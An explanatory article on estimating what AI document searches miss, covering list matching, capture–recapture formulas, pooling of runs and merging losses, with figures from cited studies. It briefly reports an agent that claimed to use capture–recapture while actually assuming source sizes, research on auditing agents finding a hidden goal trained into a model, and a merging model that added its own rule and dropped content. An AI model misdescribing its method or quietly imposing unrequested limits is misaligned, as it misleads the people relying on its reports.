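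Reference numbers, such as a contract and clause number or a paper's permanent identifier, help match items across the two lists. Names and dates are less reliable. Romanov and Niederer found misspelled author names and wrong titles in references to real papers, and some references gave the year of an early draft instead of the year of publication. Requiring the same author, title and year for a match would count some of these papers twice.

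Two lists can also look more different than they really are because they include different kinds of documents. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* compared AI tools with published reviews in cardiology. The tools returned guidelines and other documents that the reviews had excluded by design, so the researchers ran a separate comparison limited to original clinical studies.

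### Have a judge rule on one-sided finds

A possible omission from the first report may be false, immaterial or a duplicate that the matching failed to catch. An entry found only on the first list may be something the second searcher missed, or an error in the report. The judge has to check each entry against its source, preferably without knowing which list the entry came from.

*Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* describes two ways to combine a human's decisions with a model's. Keeping a paper if either accepts it raises recall, while keeping it only if both accept it raises precision. Someone looking for omissions needs the first rule, because the second discards every paper that only one of them accepted.

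The first rule can leave the judge with a lot to read. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested models from 2024 and earlier on 23 medical reviews. In a small test set, 66 pairs, made up of two models or a human and a model, missed no relevant paper. On the full search results, at most about one in seven of the papers that each of these pairs kept was relevant.

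The judge should not assume that either side is usually right. Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, had two people and OpenAI's GPT-5 assess the full text of 251 papers for three orthopaedic reviews, and a senior author settled the disputes. When the two people agreed with each other, GPT-5 disagreed with them seven times. The senior author sided with GPT-5 in four of these disputes and with the people in three. One of the four was an eligible study that the people had missed, but GPT-5 also rejected two eligible studies.

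Vivekanantha and colleagues assumed that any decision was correct if GPT-5 and both people agreed on it, so they would not have noticed a study that all three wrongly rejected. GPT-5 had also done the earlier screening of abstracts, so nobody saw the full text of anything it rejected at that stage. Checking a sample of the agreed decisions would have taken little work and might have caught some studies that all three wrongly rejected.

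### Using a model as the second reader

Studies disagree about how well models compare with human screeners. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025) describes otto-SR, a system that kept 96.7% of relevant papers in a screening test, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers. Its developers also used it to redo and update 12 medical reviews from the Cochrane Library. After two people reviewed every discrepancy, a revised version of the paper reports 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. In the new analyses, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, since the developers were also updating the reviews.

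The results were less favourable to models in a review with vaguer criteria. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) describes a search for studies of the social meaning of people's gaze, which an abstract may discuss without using the word "gaze". The lead researcher screened 1,131 records, and four trained students divided up the same records and screened them too. GPT-5.4 and two versions of Gemini then screened them in seven runs. Full-text reading confirmed 316 records as eligible.

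The lead researcher, the student team and two identical runs of GPT-5.4 each kept 82% or 83% of the eligible records. The combinations differed much more:

| Combination | Eligible records kept, out of 316 | Records to read in full |
|---|---|---|
| Lead researcher and student team | 310 | 647 |
| Lead researcher and GPT-5.4 | 307 | 648 |
| Student team and GPT-5.4 | 296 | 648 |
| Gemini 3 and GPT-5.4 | 295 | 820 |
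| Two identical runs of GPT-5.4 | 276 | 548 |

The lead researcher spent almost 20 hours screening, while a run of GPT-5.4 took an estimated 12 to 24 minutes of a person's attention. Adding GPT-5.4 to one human screener therefore seems worth the extra time, but its performance depends on the set-up. GPT-5.4 kept 83% of eligible records when given them in files of about 100, but only 67% when given them all at once.

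Seven eligible records appeared in only one of the nine outputs. The lead researcher found six of them and the student team found the other. This is some evidence that people notice records that models overlook, but the comparison favoured people in several ways. For example, the lead researcher also decided alone which records were eligible after reading the full texts, and so may have tended to confirm earlier choices. Models found the six eligible records that both the lead researcher and the students had missed, but none of these counted as a unique find because at least two model runs caught each one.

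The later model runs also could not add to the list of eligible records, because the researchers had already chosen which papers to read in full. One of these runs kept 13 records that nobody had read. When the researchers looked at the abstracts again, 11 were clearly irrelevant and two might have been eligible.

All nine outputs depended on the same database search and on an initial screen in which the lead researcher removed 4,160 of 5,291 records by title alone. No combination of screeners could recover a study that the search missed or the initial screen removed.

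### What low and high overlap mean

Low overlap proves that a single search is incomplete, provided that the judge has first removed the false and immaterial entries. Suppose two lists each contain 40 genuine material liabilities and share only 20. The company then has at least 60, so neither list can have a recall above 40/60, or 67%. For any list A compared with a list B,

recall of A ≤ |A| / |A ∪ B|

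and if the lists are equally long, the right-hand side equals (1 + J) / 2. If every reference in Romanov and Niederer's test had belonged in the target set, a typical ChatGPT run could have had a recall of at most about 66%, and a typical Gemini run at most about 55%. Merging more lists can lower this ceiling further. Three ChatGPT runs produced 40 different papers, about twice as many as a single run, so one run could have found at most about half of the target set.

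The formula gives no lower limit on recall. In the scanned-pages example, a Jaccard index of 90% allows a recall of up to 95%, but each model's actual recall was 76%. We would expect high overlap between two nearly complete searches, but also between two searches with the same limitation.

Agreement between two runs can be misleading, as Figalová and colleagues' results show. Their two GPT-5.4 runs made the same decision on 92% of records, while the lead researcher and the students agreed on only 73%. Yet both runs missed the same 40 eligible records, while the people missed six. If the runs had missed records independently, they would have had only about nine misses in common. Such shared misses also limit any estimate of the remaining omissions that relies on the overlap between two lists.

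High overlap is therefore more reassuring when the searchers used different search tools, terms and starting documents. The buyer whose two models agreed on 90% of their findings would have to check the coverage records to discover that neither model had opened a scanned page.

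## Estimating what both searches missed

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, tag them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count the tags. If four fifths of the second batch have tags, the first catch probably contained about four fifths of the fish. This method, capture–recapture, also works for two searches of a data room. The liabilities on the first list correspond to the tagged fish, and the share of the second list that also appears on the first estimates the first search's recall.

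### Three counts and one assumption

Let N be the unknown number of material liabilities. Suppose search A finds each of them with probability p_A and search B with probability p_B. The two lists will then contain about N·p_A and N·p_B liabilities. If the searches are independent, A's finding a liability does not change the chance that B finds it, and about N·p_A·p_B liabilities will be on both lists. Writing N_A and N_B for the lengths of the lists and N_AB for the number of shared items gives

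N_A × N_B / N_AB ≈ (N·p_A)(N·p_B) / (N·p_A·p_B) = N

The two probabilities cancel out, so the buyer doesn't need to know how good either search is. The result is known as the Lincoln–Petersen estimate, after Petersen, who devised it for fish in a Danish fjord in 1896, and Lincoln, who used it for waterfowl in 1930. Subtracting the items already found leaves

missed by both ≈ (N_A − N_AB)(N_B − N_AB) / N_AB

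Suppose the due diligence report lists 40 genuine liabilities, the second search finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 35 / 28 = 50. The two searches found 40 + 35 − 28 = 47 different liabilities, so about three are missing from both lists.

The judge has to match the lists and remove false entries before anyone applies the formula. If the judge recognised only 20 of the 28 shared liabilities, the estimated total would rise to 70 and the estimated number missed to 15. False entries also inflate the estimate if they appear on only one list, because they make that list longer without adding to the overlap.

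### The margin of error

The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives no margin of error, and it is unreliable in extreme cases. If the lists have no items in common, it divides by zero. If every item on the second list is also on the first, its estimate of the number missed is zero, even when both lists are short.

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2013) uses Bayes' theorem to derive better formulas. It assumes that every item is equally likely to be found and that, before the searches, all possible totals are about equally likely. The formulas depend on whether both searchers tried to find everything or each stopped after finding a preset number of items. Below, a is the number of items only on A's list, b the number only on B's list, and m the number on both.

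| | Both try to find everything | Each stops at a preset number |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number missed | (a + 1)(b + 1) / m | (a + 1)(b + 1) / (m − 2) |
| Variance | (a + 1)(b + 1)(N_A + 1)(N_B + 1) / (m²(m − 1)) | (a + 1)(b + 1)(N_A − 1)(N_B − 1) / ((m − 2)²(m − 3)) |
| Smallest m for the expected number | 1 | 3 |
| Smallest m for the variance | 2 | 4 |
| Result for a = 12, b = 7, m = 28 | 3.7, standard deviation 2.7 | 4.0, standard deviation 2.9 |

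The first column suits a search for every liability. The second would apply if the buyer had told the models to list exactly 40 and 35 liabilities. Either way, the two searches probably missed about four liabilities. Chapman's commonly used 1951 formula gives 2.9. Webster and Kemp show that Chapman's estimate is always lower than theirs for lists of preset length, and that the gap is largest when the lists share few items or one list is much longer than the other.

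A small overlap makes the estimate almost useless. Webster and Kemp recalculated a published example in which lists of 21 and 19 people had one person in common. Their formula gives an expected total of 438 but no standard deviation, because the variance is undefined when the lists share only one person.

The number missed can't be negative, so its distribution is lopsided. In the due diligence example, the first column's assumptions imply about a 7% chance that the searches missed no liabilities and a 4% chance that they missed ten or more. A buyer might reasonably accept those odds, but they depend entirely on the assumptions.

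### Liabilities that neither search can find

Now suppose the company has another 30 liabilities, all in side agreements that the seller never uploaded. Neither search can find them, so the lists still contain 40 and 35 items with 28 in common. The estimated total is still 50, with the same standard deviation. But the company has 80 liabilities, so the searches have found 47 of 80, or 59%, rather than the estimated 94%, and have missed 33.

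The size of this error follows from the same algebra. Let c be the covariance of the two searches' finds, which is the share of liabilities that both find minus p_A·p_B, the share expected under independence. The lists then have about N(p_A·p_B + c) items in common, and

estimate ≈ (N·p_A)(N·p_B) / (N(p_A·p_B + c)) = N / (1 + c/(p_A·p_B))

In the example, p_A is 40/80 and p_B is 35/80, so their product is about 0.219. The shared liabilities make up 28/80, or 0.35, of the total, so c is about 0.131. Since 0.35 is 1.6 times the product, the estimate is 80/1.6 = 50.

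The covariance of the misses is the same as that of the finds. If misses coincide more often than they would by chance, c is positive and the estimate is too low. This can happen even if neither searcher influences the other, because some items may be hard for both to find. Webster and Kemp warn that their formulas fail most dramatically when one group of items is much harder to find than the rest.

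The error can be large when recall is low, because c is then divided by a small number. Suppose two research agents each find a quarter of the relevant papers, which is about what the newer agents found in *TaxoBench*. If their searches were independent, they would have 6.25% of the relevant papers in common. If they had 12.5% in common instead, the estimated total would be half the true one.

The covariance can also be negative. If one model searches mostly contracts and the other mostly court filings, they will find few of the same items and the estimate will be too high. *Use of the capture-recapture technique* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996) describes both directions of error in a test of the method on literature searches. For two AI searches, a positive covariance seems more likely, since the same items tend to be hard for both to find.

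### Tests against known totals

An experiment with planted errors shows how large this bias can be in practice. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review code, tutorials and presentation scripts containing 150 planted errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 56 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common. Song did not calculate a capture–recapture estimate, but the published counts are enough to do so:

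56 × 64 / 35 ≈ 102 errors in total

The two reviews found 85 different errors, so the formula gives an estimate of about 17 missed errors, but they missed 65. The Webster–Kemp formula gives 19, with a standard deviation of 7.7, so the true number was about six standard deviations above that estimate. Someone relying on the first estimate would believe that the reviews had found 83% of the errors when they had found 57%.

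A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. It could have counted a finding that was on the right line but described a different problem. But the estimate would have been correct only if the reviewers had shared about 24 finds instead of 35, so about 11 of the shared finds would have to be false matches to account for the wrong estimate. Only one in five planted errors was an omission, so this mainly tests the formula rather than how well models notice omissions.

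The abstract-screening experiment by Figalová and colleagues allows two more tests. Applying the formula to their counts gives very different results for repeated runs of one model and for two groups of people:

| Two searches | Found by both | Found by only one | Estimated missed by both | Known to be missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, planted errors | 35 | 50 | 17 | 65 |
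| GPT-5.4 run twice, eligible records | 247 | 29 | 1 | 40 |
| Lead researcher and students, eligible records | 212 | 98 | 11 | 6 |

The two GPT-5.4 runs agreed so closely that the formula estimated they had both missed only one record, but they had both missed at least 40. Its estimate for the people was reasonable, and may be even closer than it looks, because they may have missed more than the six known records. Both counts are minimums because the researchers confirmed a record as eligible only if at least one of four screenings, two by people and two by models, had kept it, and they could not obtain the full text of 63 records.

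The true number missed was almost four times the estimate in the first test and at least 47 times the estimate in the second, so a buyer can't correct an estimate by multiplying it by a standard factor. Trying several factors can still help. If the purchase would make sense with 3 missed liabilities but not with 11, the decision depends on an assumption that the buyer can't check using the overlap between the two searches.

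Software engineers have tested the method on software inspections, in which several people read the same document and list its defects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) compared estimates from real inspections of requirements documents with the actual number of defects. The estimates tended to be too low, and they were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. The paper's preferred model allowed for some defects being harder to find than others.

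Briand and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which inspectors guessed what share of the defects they had found. The median error was zero, so the guesses were not systematically too high or too low, but the median doesn't show how far off individual guesses were. The result also leaves open whether AI searchers can judge their own recall as well.

### What a third search adds

Two lists provide three counts: the items on both, the items only on the first and the items only on the second. The formula uses all three to estimate N, p_A and p_B, so no data remain to test whether the searches were independent.

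A third search gives seven counts, one for each combination of lists on which an item can appear. Suppose search C also finds 35 liabilities, two of them new:

| Searches that found the liability | Number of liabilities |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 |
| A and B only | 8 |
| A and C only | 8 |
| B and C only | 5 |
| A only | 4 |
| B only | 2 |
| C only | 2 |

Statisticians often analyse such counts with log-linear models, which can allow for pairs of searches that tend to find the same items. If the model allows for dependence between every pair, the estimated number missed by all three is

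(20 × 4 × 2 × 2) / (8 × 8 × 5) = 1

The top row multiplies the count of items on all three lists by the counts of items on exactly one, and the bottom row multiplies the counts of items on exactly two. Adding the one missed item to the 49 found again gives an estimated total of 50.

This no longer requires the searches to be independent, but it does assume that the link between A's finds and B's finds, measured as an odds ratio, is as strong among the items C missed as among those C found. The data can't show whether this is true, because the items C missed include any that all three missed. If another 30 liabilities are in side agreements that none of the searches could reach, all seven counts stay the same, so the estimate is still one when the true number missed is 31.

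Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, show that every such method needs an untestable assumption about how the unseen items relate to the seen ones. Models that fit the observed counts equally well can therefore give arbitrarily different totals. They argue that researchers should publish an estimate only if they can justify the assumption from what they know about the data, and should test how much the result changes under other assumptions.

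Webster and Kemp are more permissive and think even a lower bound is better than no estimate. That seems reasonable if the buyer treats the figure as a minimum and has good reason to think the covariance is positive. But the buyer can't use the figure to show that only four liabilities are missing.

#### Separating easy items from hard ones

One partial remedy is to make separate estimates for groups of items that differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose a company has 100 liabilities, half in the main text of contracts and half in annexes. Two independent searches each find 80% of the first group and 20% of the second:

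| | Found by A | Found by B | Found by both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 40 | 40 | 32 | 50 |
| Annexes | 10 | 10 | 2 | 50 |
| All together | 50 | 50 | 34 | 74 |

The separate estimates add up to the correct total of 100, while the combined estimate is 74. But the estimate for the annexes is based on only two items that both searches found. The Webster–Kemp formula gives an estimate of about 40 missed items there, with a standard deviation of about 50. If neither search found anything in the annexes, there would be no data for estimating how many items they missed there.

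*Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) describes a more general version of this approach. The searches must be independent among items with the same measured features, such as document type, length or language. If the searches remain dependent in a way that nobody can measure or model, the total cannot be identified.

#### Chao's lower bound

Another method, from the statistician Anne Chao, aims only for a minimum. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) gives the usual formula:

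estimated minimum total = n + f₁² / (2f₂)

where n is the number of different items found, f₁ the number found exactly once and f₂ the number found exactly twice. Suppose ten runs find 60 liabilities, of which 12 appear in one run and eight in two. The estimated minimum is 60 + 144/16 = 69, so at least nine more are probably missing. Many items found only once suggest that further searching would turn up new ones.

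The formula allows for some differences in how easy items are to find, but *Better lower bounds for missing species* (2016) notes that it severely underestimates the total when those differences are large. An item that no run could find adds to neither f₁ nor f₂.

The method can work well when repeated samples come from the same collection. *Apodex Discovery* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an AI agent had to estimate how many useful documents several sources held without reading everything. The agent drew 450 samples from one source and got 391 different documents, of which 336 appeared once and 51 twice. Chao's formula gave an estimate of 1,498, which matched the source's actual size.

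But the agent ran this calculation only on its second attempt. On the first, it said it was using capture–recapture but assumed that each source held about 100 documents. It estimated a total of 108 useful documents, when there were 1,505. A separate AI reviewer noticed, and the second attempt gave 2,471, which was closer but still much too high. A buyer who receives an AI-written estimate of omissions should therefore ask for the counts and recalculate it.

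#### A narrower question

If some items are nearly impossible to find, it may be better to estimate only the number of items whose chance of being found exceeds some threshold, rather than the total. Johndrow, Lum and Manrique-Vallier (2016) propose this in *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples*. In their simulations, it gave much more accurate estimates, even when compared with the full total. For the buyer, the estimate might cover every liability that a search of this kind has at least a 10% chance of finding. It would not cover the side agreements, but the threshold would make that limit explicit.

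### Using the estimate to decide when to stop

People who write literature reviews have long wanted a rule for when to stop searching. One option is to stop when the overlap between searches suggests that they have found most of the relevant papers.

In an encouraging early test, Spoor and colleagues looked for randomised trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*, once by searching the Medline database and once by going through the journal by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials and that the two searches together had missed two, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to six. The hand search missed trials because people overlooked them, while the Medline search missed trials that were badly indexed or whose abstracts didn't describe the study design. Independence is therefore more plausible here than for two runs of the same model.

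Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009), in *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule*, applied the method to a completed review of decision-support tools for osteoporosis. Searches of four databases had found 1,246 potentially relevant articles, and the model estimated that 1,838 existed. After full-text reading, 42 articles remained, out of an estimated 49. The estimated gap was much larger for potentially relevant articles than for those that proved relevant. Kastner and colleagues called for more studies before anyone relied on the method as a stopping rule.

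A later review of trauma care shows how such a rule could fail. Stelfox, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews*, suggested that reviewers might stop once they had found 80% of the estimated total. Their own figures for articles that deserved a full reading changed sharply when they added a third database:

| Databases searched | Articles found | Estimated total (95% confidence interval) | Share found |
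|---|---|---|---|
| Medline and Embase | 174 | 186 (180–194) | 94% |
| Medline, Embase and CINAHL | 186 | 236 (211–284) | 79% |

The 80% rule would have allowed them to stop after two databases but not after three. The third database added 12 articles, exactly the number missing by the first estimate, but by the new estimate another 50 remained. The two confidence intervals don't overlap, because each covers chance variation only under its own model. The estimates for articles finally included in the review were much steadier, at 42 and then 43.

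The estimate can depend as much on the model as on the choice of databases. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes work by Rücker and others, who fitted two models to the search results for each of two medical reviews. For the first review, one model estimated 82 missing articles and the other 127. For the second, the estimates were 140 and 188.

Few such estimates have been checked against a later, fuller list. *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (Loe and Jensen, 2018) used two reviews from 2007 on finding communities in networks. One cited 43 relevant papers and the other 55, with 20 in common, which gives an estimated total of 118. A much longer review from 2010 cited 112 relevant papers from before 2008. The two totals are close, but the later review shared an author with one of the earlier ones and may have been incomplete.

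Loe and Jensen also tried to build a stopping rule by comparing the top results of two academic search engines. The rule recalculates the estimated total as the user reads further down both lists, and sets the stopping point where the estimated share found stops changing. For "rechargeable batteries", the engines returned such different papers that the estimated total kept growing, so the rule gave no sensible place to stop. If two engines instead returned nearly identical results, the estimated share found would approach 100% even though the second engine had added almost nothing. Only two of the 50 search terms they tried gave the clearest kind of stopping point.

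*Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* argues that anyone who stops a search early should state the recall they were aiming for and how confident they are of having reached it. An overlap estimate can supply both numbers, but the confidence figure depends on the assumption that the two searches' misses were independent. The two GPT-5.4 runs in Figalová and colleagues' experiment had an estimated recall above 99%, which would have passed almost any such rule, but their actual recall was at most 87%. Reading a random sample of the rejected records is a check that doesn't assume independence.

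For a buyer comparing two AI searches, a high estimate is more useful than a low one. An estimate of 20 missing liabilities is a good reason to keep looking if the matching is sound and the two models searched the same material, but an estimate of three is only a weak reason to stop.

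## Pooling the findings of many runs and models

A buyer who suspects that liabilities are still missing can run more searches and combine the findings in one list. This costs little with AI searchers, but it is harder to remove the errors afterwards without also discarding rare genuine finds.

Pooling differs from voting, which also combines several models but keeps an answer only if most of them give it. Voting suits questions with one right answer, because an answer that only one model gives is probably a mistake. But a check for omissions is meant to find items that most searches missed. If nine runs skip the annex to a loan agreement and a tenth finds a guarantee there, pooling keeps the guarantee but voting discards it.

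A majority vote can discard right answers that some models found. In an October 2026 test, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option legal questions. At least one model chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The vote therefore got 43 questions wrong that at least one model had answered correctly. It also did worse than the best single model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so a wrong answer could easily win the vote.

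If 15 people each picked one of the four options at random, at least one of them would be right on 98.7% of the questions, so the 98.4% is less impressive than it looks. Individually, the models did much better than chance, but a pool that contains the right answer only helps a person who can recognise it. Pooled findings from an open search also need a judge, who has no fixed set of options to choose from.

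### How much pooling should add

Suppose search i finds any given material item with probability p_i, and so misses it with probability 1 − p_i. If the searches are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is the product of those probabilities. The expected recall of the pool is then

pooled recall = 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2) … (1 − p_n) = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

If three independent searches each find 60% of the liabilities, pooling their findings should raise recall to 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. If the buyer kept only the liabilities that at least two searches found, recall would be 64.8%, hardly better than a single search.

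Now suppose that no search can find one fifth of the liabilities, perhaps because they appear only on scanned pages, and that each search has a 75% chance of finding each of the others. A single search still has a recall of 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. But three searches together reach only 0.8 × (1 − 0.25³), or 78.8%, and no number of searches can exceed 80%.

| Searches pooled | Recall if every item is equally findable | Recall if one fifth is invisible |
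|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
| 3 | 93.6% | 78.8% |
| 5 | 99.0% | 79.9% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

For a company with 50 material liabilities, three searches would miss about three liabilities in the first case and about 11 in the second. Real items rarely divide neatly into visible and invisible, but the formula will overstate the pool's recall whenever the same items tend to be hard for every search to find. The formula is best used as an optimistic forecast to compare with what the extra runs find.

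### What extra runs found in practice

The most encouraging result comes from an experiment on false statements rather than omissions. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (November 2026), Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answer 160 cardiology questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared each claim in the answers with passages from European treatment guidelines and flagged any that the passages contradicted. The researchers ran this check three times with each of four ways of retrieving the passages. They checked every flag by hand, and a doctor confirmed 59 different false claims.

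A single run caught between 36% and 41% of the 59, depending on how it retrieved the passages. Three runs pooled caught between 71% and 80%. More than half of the claims in each pool came from just one run, and only about 12% came from all three. Based on the published counts, keeping only the claims that at least two of three runs flagged would have caught between 27% and 34%, fewer than a single run.

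These gains are close to what the formula predicts for independent runs. At 41% per run it gives 80%, which is what the best retrieval method achieved, and at 36% it gives 73%, compared with an actual 71%. But two features of the experiment probably flatter pooling:

- The 59 include only false claims that at least one run flagged, so a claim that every run missed does not lower anyone's recall. Such claims did exist. The doctor reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found five of them wrong. Masimov and colleagues estimate that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 6.7%.
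- Each run appears to have started from a newly written answer. If a false claim was not in the first answer, the first run had no chance to catch it. Three checks of one fixed report would probably overlap more.

Repeated runs at a fixed task did add much less in Chen and colleagues' experiments from August 2026. In one, Chen and colleagues went back to their lists of 15 words and asked models up to 16 times for every word that met a simple condition. The largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, fell well behind the formula:

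| Answers pooled | Actual recall | Recall if the answers were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 64% | 79% |
| 4 | 71% | 96% |
| 8 | 80% | over 99% |
| 16 | 84% | over 99% |

When the researchers asked the same model about each of the 15 words separately, it found about 98% of the matching words, which was better than it did in 16 attempts at the whole list. If the buyer can list every candidate, such as every clause in a contract, checking them one at a time is probably a better use of the same effort than repeating an open search.

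The models did worse when they had to supply the words themselves. Chen and colleagues pooled ten answers per item, apparently on their dictionary task, though a caption labels it as the 15-word task. Pooled recall ranged from 43% to 55% across four sizes of Qwen2.5. For the largest model, ten answers raised recall only from 42% to 49%. Between 90% and 95% of the pooled words were not on the reference lists, though some were probably good synonyms. Models newer than Qwen2.5 may well produce more varied or more complete answers.

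Pooling can help more when a single run tends to settle on a hypothesis too early. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers had an AI agent try to identify a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. The agent could use conversations with the model, its training data and tools for examining its internal workings. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time and often fixated on an early hypothesis. When the researchers combined the findings of many agents run in parallel, the success rate rose to 42%.

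A new agent may begin with a different hypothesis, so starting again is a sensible remedy for fixation. But if the runs had been independent and success had required only one correct run, four agents would have been enough to reach 43%. The combined result from many agents suggests that their failures were related, that the combining step did not always select the right answer, or both.

### Sorting the pool

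It is tempting to have the model that produced the finds also sort them. Chen and colleagues tried this by showing each pooled word to the same model and asking whether it really fitted the definition. For Qwen2.5-14B, the results were

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 40% | 14% |
| Ten answers pooled | 52% | 6% |
| Ten answers pooled, then filtered | 39% | 17% |

Combining ten answers and checking every word produced a list about as good as one ordinary answer, with no clear improvement at any of the four model sizes. The models had been much better at judging words the researchers chose than words they proposed themselves. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's own wrong proposals are harder to reject because they tend to be borderline cases.

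*The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, November 2026) comes closer to the buyer's problem. The researchers asked GPT-5.6 Sol to read the documents for a due diligence task and list the points a good report should cover, such as the total value of a contract or a mismatch between a summary and the schedule behind it. The system searched the same documents in several ways: freely, provision by provision, by following names from one document to another, and by starting from stated facts. It then pooled the results. On four test tasks, the pools contained 88% of the points on lists that experienced professionals had written.

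Each pool had between 336 and 478 entries, however, while the professionals' lists had between 58 and 73. To shorten the pools, the researchers ranked entries by how closely they resembled their nearest neighbours in the pool, so a point that the system produced many times in different words would rank high. The top 60 entries contained only 35% of the points on the professionals' lists, and the top 200 contained only 72%. A selection of 60 entries made using those lists contained the full 88%.

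The missing points were already in the pool, but the ranking had put them too low. Having a language model prune the entries removed useful rare points and gave a worse combined score for recall and precision than leaving the pool alone. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only four test tasks and the model that wrote the entries also decided which ones matched.

Recurrence still helps in deciding which findings the judge should look at first. In the cardiology experiment, 56% of the claims flagged under all four retrieval methods were confirmed as false, compared with 26% of those flagged under only one. But the claims flagged under only one method included 13 of the 59 false claims. Requiring at least three of the four methods to agree would have spared the doctor 64 false alarms but missed 21 real errors. If the buyer's lawyers have time for only part of the list, they should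 probably begin with the recurrent findings, then take the single-source ones in order of how much each would cost if it were real.

When only one run or model reports a finding, someone still has to check it against the documents. In a software security experiment, Anthropic had 45 agents look for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings on a shared forum. A separate arbiter agent then did this checking, deciding whether each submitted vulnerability was valid and new. A liability may be harder to judge than a vulnerability, because an agent can often demonstrate a software flaw by running the program.

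### Losing finds in the final report

A confirmed finding can still disappear when someone turns the pooled findings into a readable report. In September 2026, Wu, Li and colleagues measured this loss in *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*. They gave 100 research questions to GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, none of which had web access. xAI's Grok 4.6 organised the three models' drafts into notes, then, in a separate call, wrote a final answer from the notes alone. They also tested a one-step method in which Grok wrote the final answer directly from the drafts.

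Another model, from DeepSeek, scored every draft and final answer against a detailed list of criteria for that question. The final answers kept almost everything that all three drafts contained, but only about half of what a single draft contained:

| Drafts that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Final answers that met it, with notes | Final answers that met it, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
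| All three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Together the drafts met 2,586 criteria, and the answers written from notes lost 302 of them. Of those 302, 205 had been met by only one draft. Criteria met by a single draft made up 16% of the pool but 68% of the losses. Like a vote, this kind of merging step is more likely to lose findings that appear in only one draft, even though nobody told it to count votes. Grok's instructions even said that agreement between drafts does not establish truth.

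Some of the losses were deliberate. For a question about insurance for investigative journalists in the Balkans, Grok's notes included a rule against naming any insurer as the best without comparing policy wordings, and the final answer scored lower on ranking providers than all but one of the drafts. That caution may have been right. The scoring model may also have credited some drafts with points they did not really make, but a stricter standard for meeting a criterion gave a similar result: the final answers kept 55% of what only one draft had.

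The merged answers also weren't clearly better overall. They averaged 71.0 points, compared with 70.5 for Claude Opus 5 alone, a difference well within chance. A buyer who replaces a good report with a merged one may therefore see some liabilities that the original missed but lose others that it listed. It seems safer to keep the best report as the base and add each confirmed finding as a separate entry.

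Writing from notes kept more of the material found in only one draft than the one-step method did, but it used about three times as much generated text. The comparison is also imperfect because Grok's version label varied. On the 68 questions where the labels matched, the one-step answers scored higher overall. The notes more certainly help someone trace an omission. If a liability is in a draft but not in the notes, it was lost when the model organised the material, and if it is in the notes but not in the report, it was lost in the writing.

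People can also merge answers with a public tool called LLM Council. As Wu and colleagues describe it, several models answer separately, then review the answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and a "chairman" model writes the final response. The experiment did not test this tool, but anyone who uses it would need to keep the original answers to see what the final response left out.

Losses at this stage are unusually easy to catch because the buyer now has a complete list to check against. If the judge has confirmed 47 liabilities, the merging step should keep all 47, so someone can number them and look for each one in the final report.

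### Deciding how many runs to pool

After each run, the buyer should record how many new liabilities the judge confirmed and how many false alarms the judge rejected. The length of the unsorted list is a poor measure of progress because it keeps growing as long as the runs make new mistakes.

In the example of the company with 50 liabilities, one fifth of them invisible, suppose each run also adds ten false entries that no other run made. On average, the first run finds 30 genuine liabilities, the second adds 7.5, the third about two and the fourth about half of one. If a lawyer needs 20 minutes to check an entry, checking the fourth run's false entries takes more than three hours, for roughly an even chance of a new liability. That could still be worthwhile if a single missed guarantee might cost more than all the liabilities already on the list.

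The searches may cost very little by comparison. In the cardiology experiment, one run cost less than two US cents per question for each retrieval method. Searching thousands of documents will cost more, but the number of runs worth pooling will often depend more on how many entries the judge has time to check than on the cost of searching.

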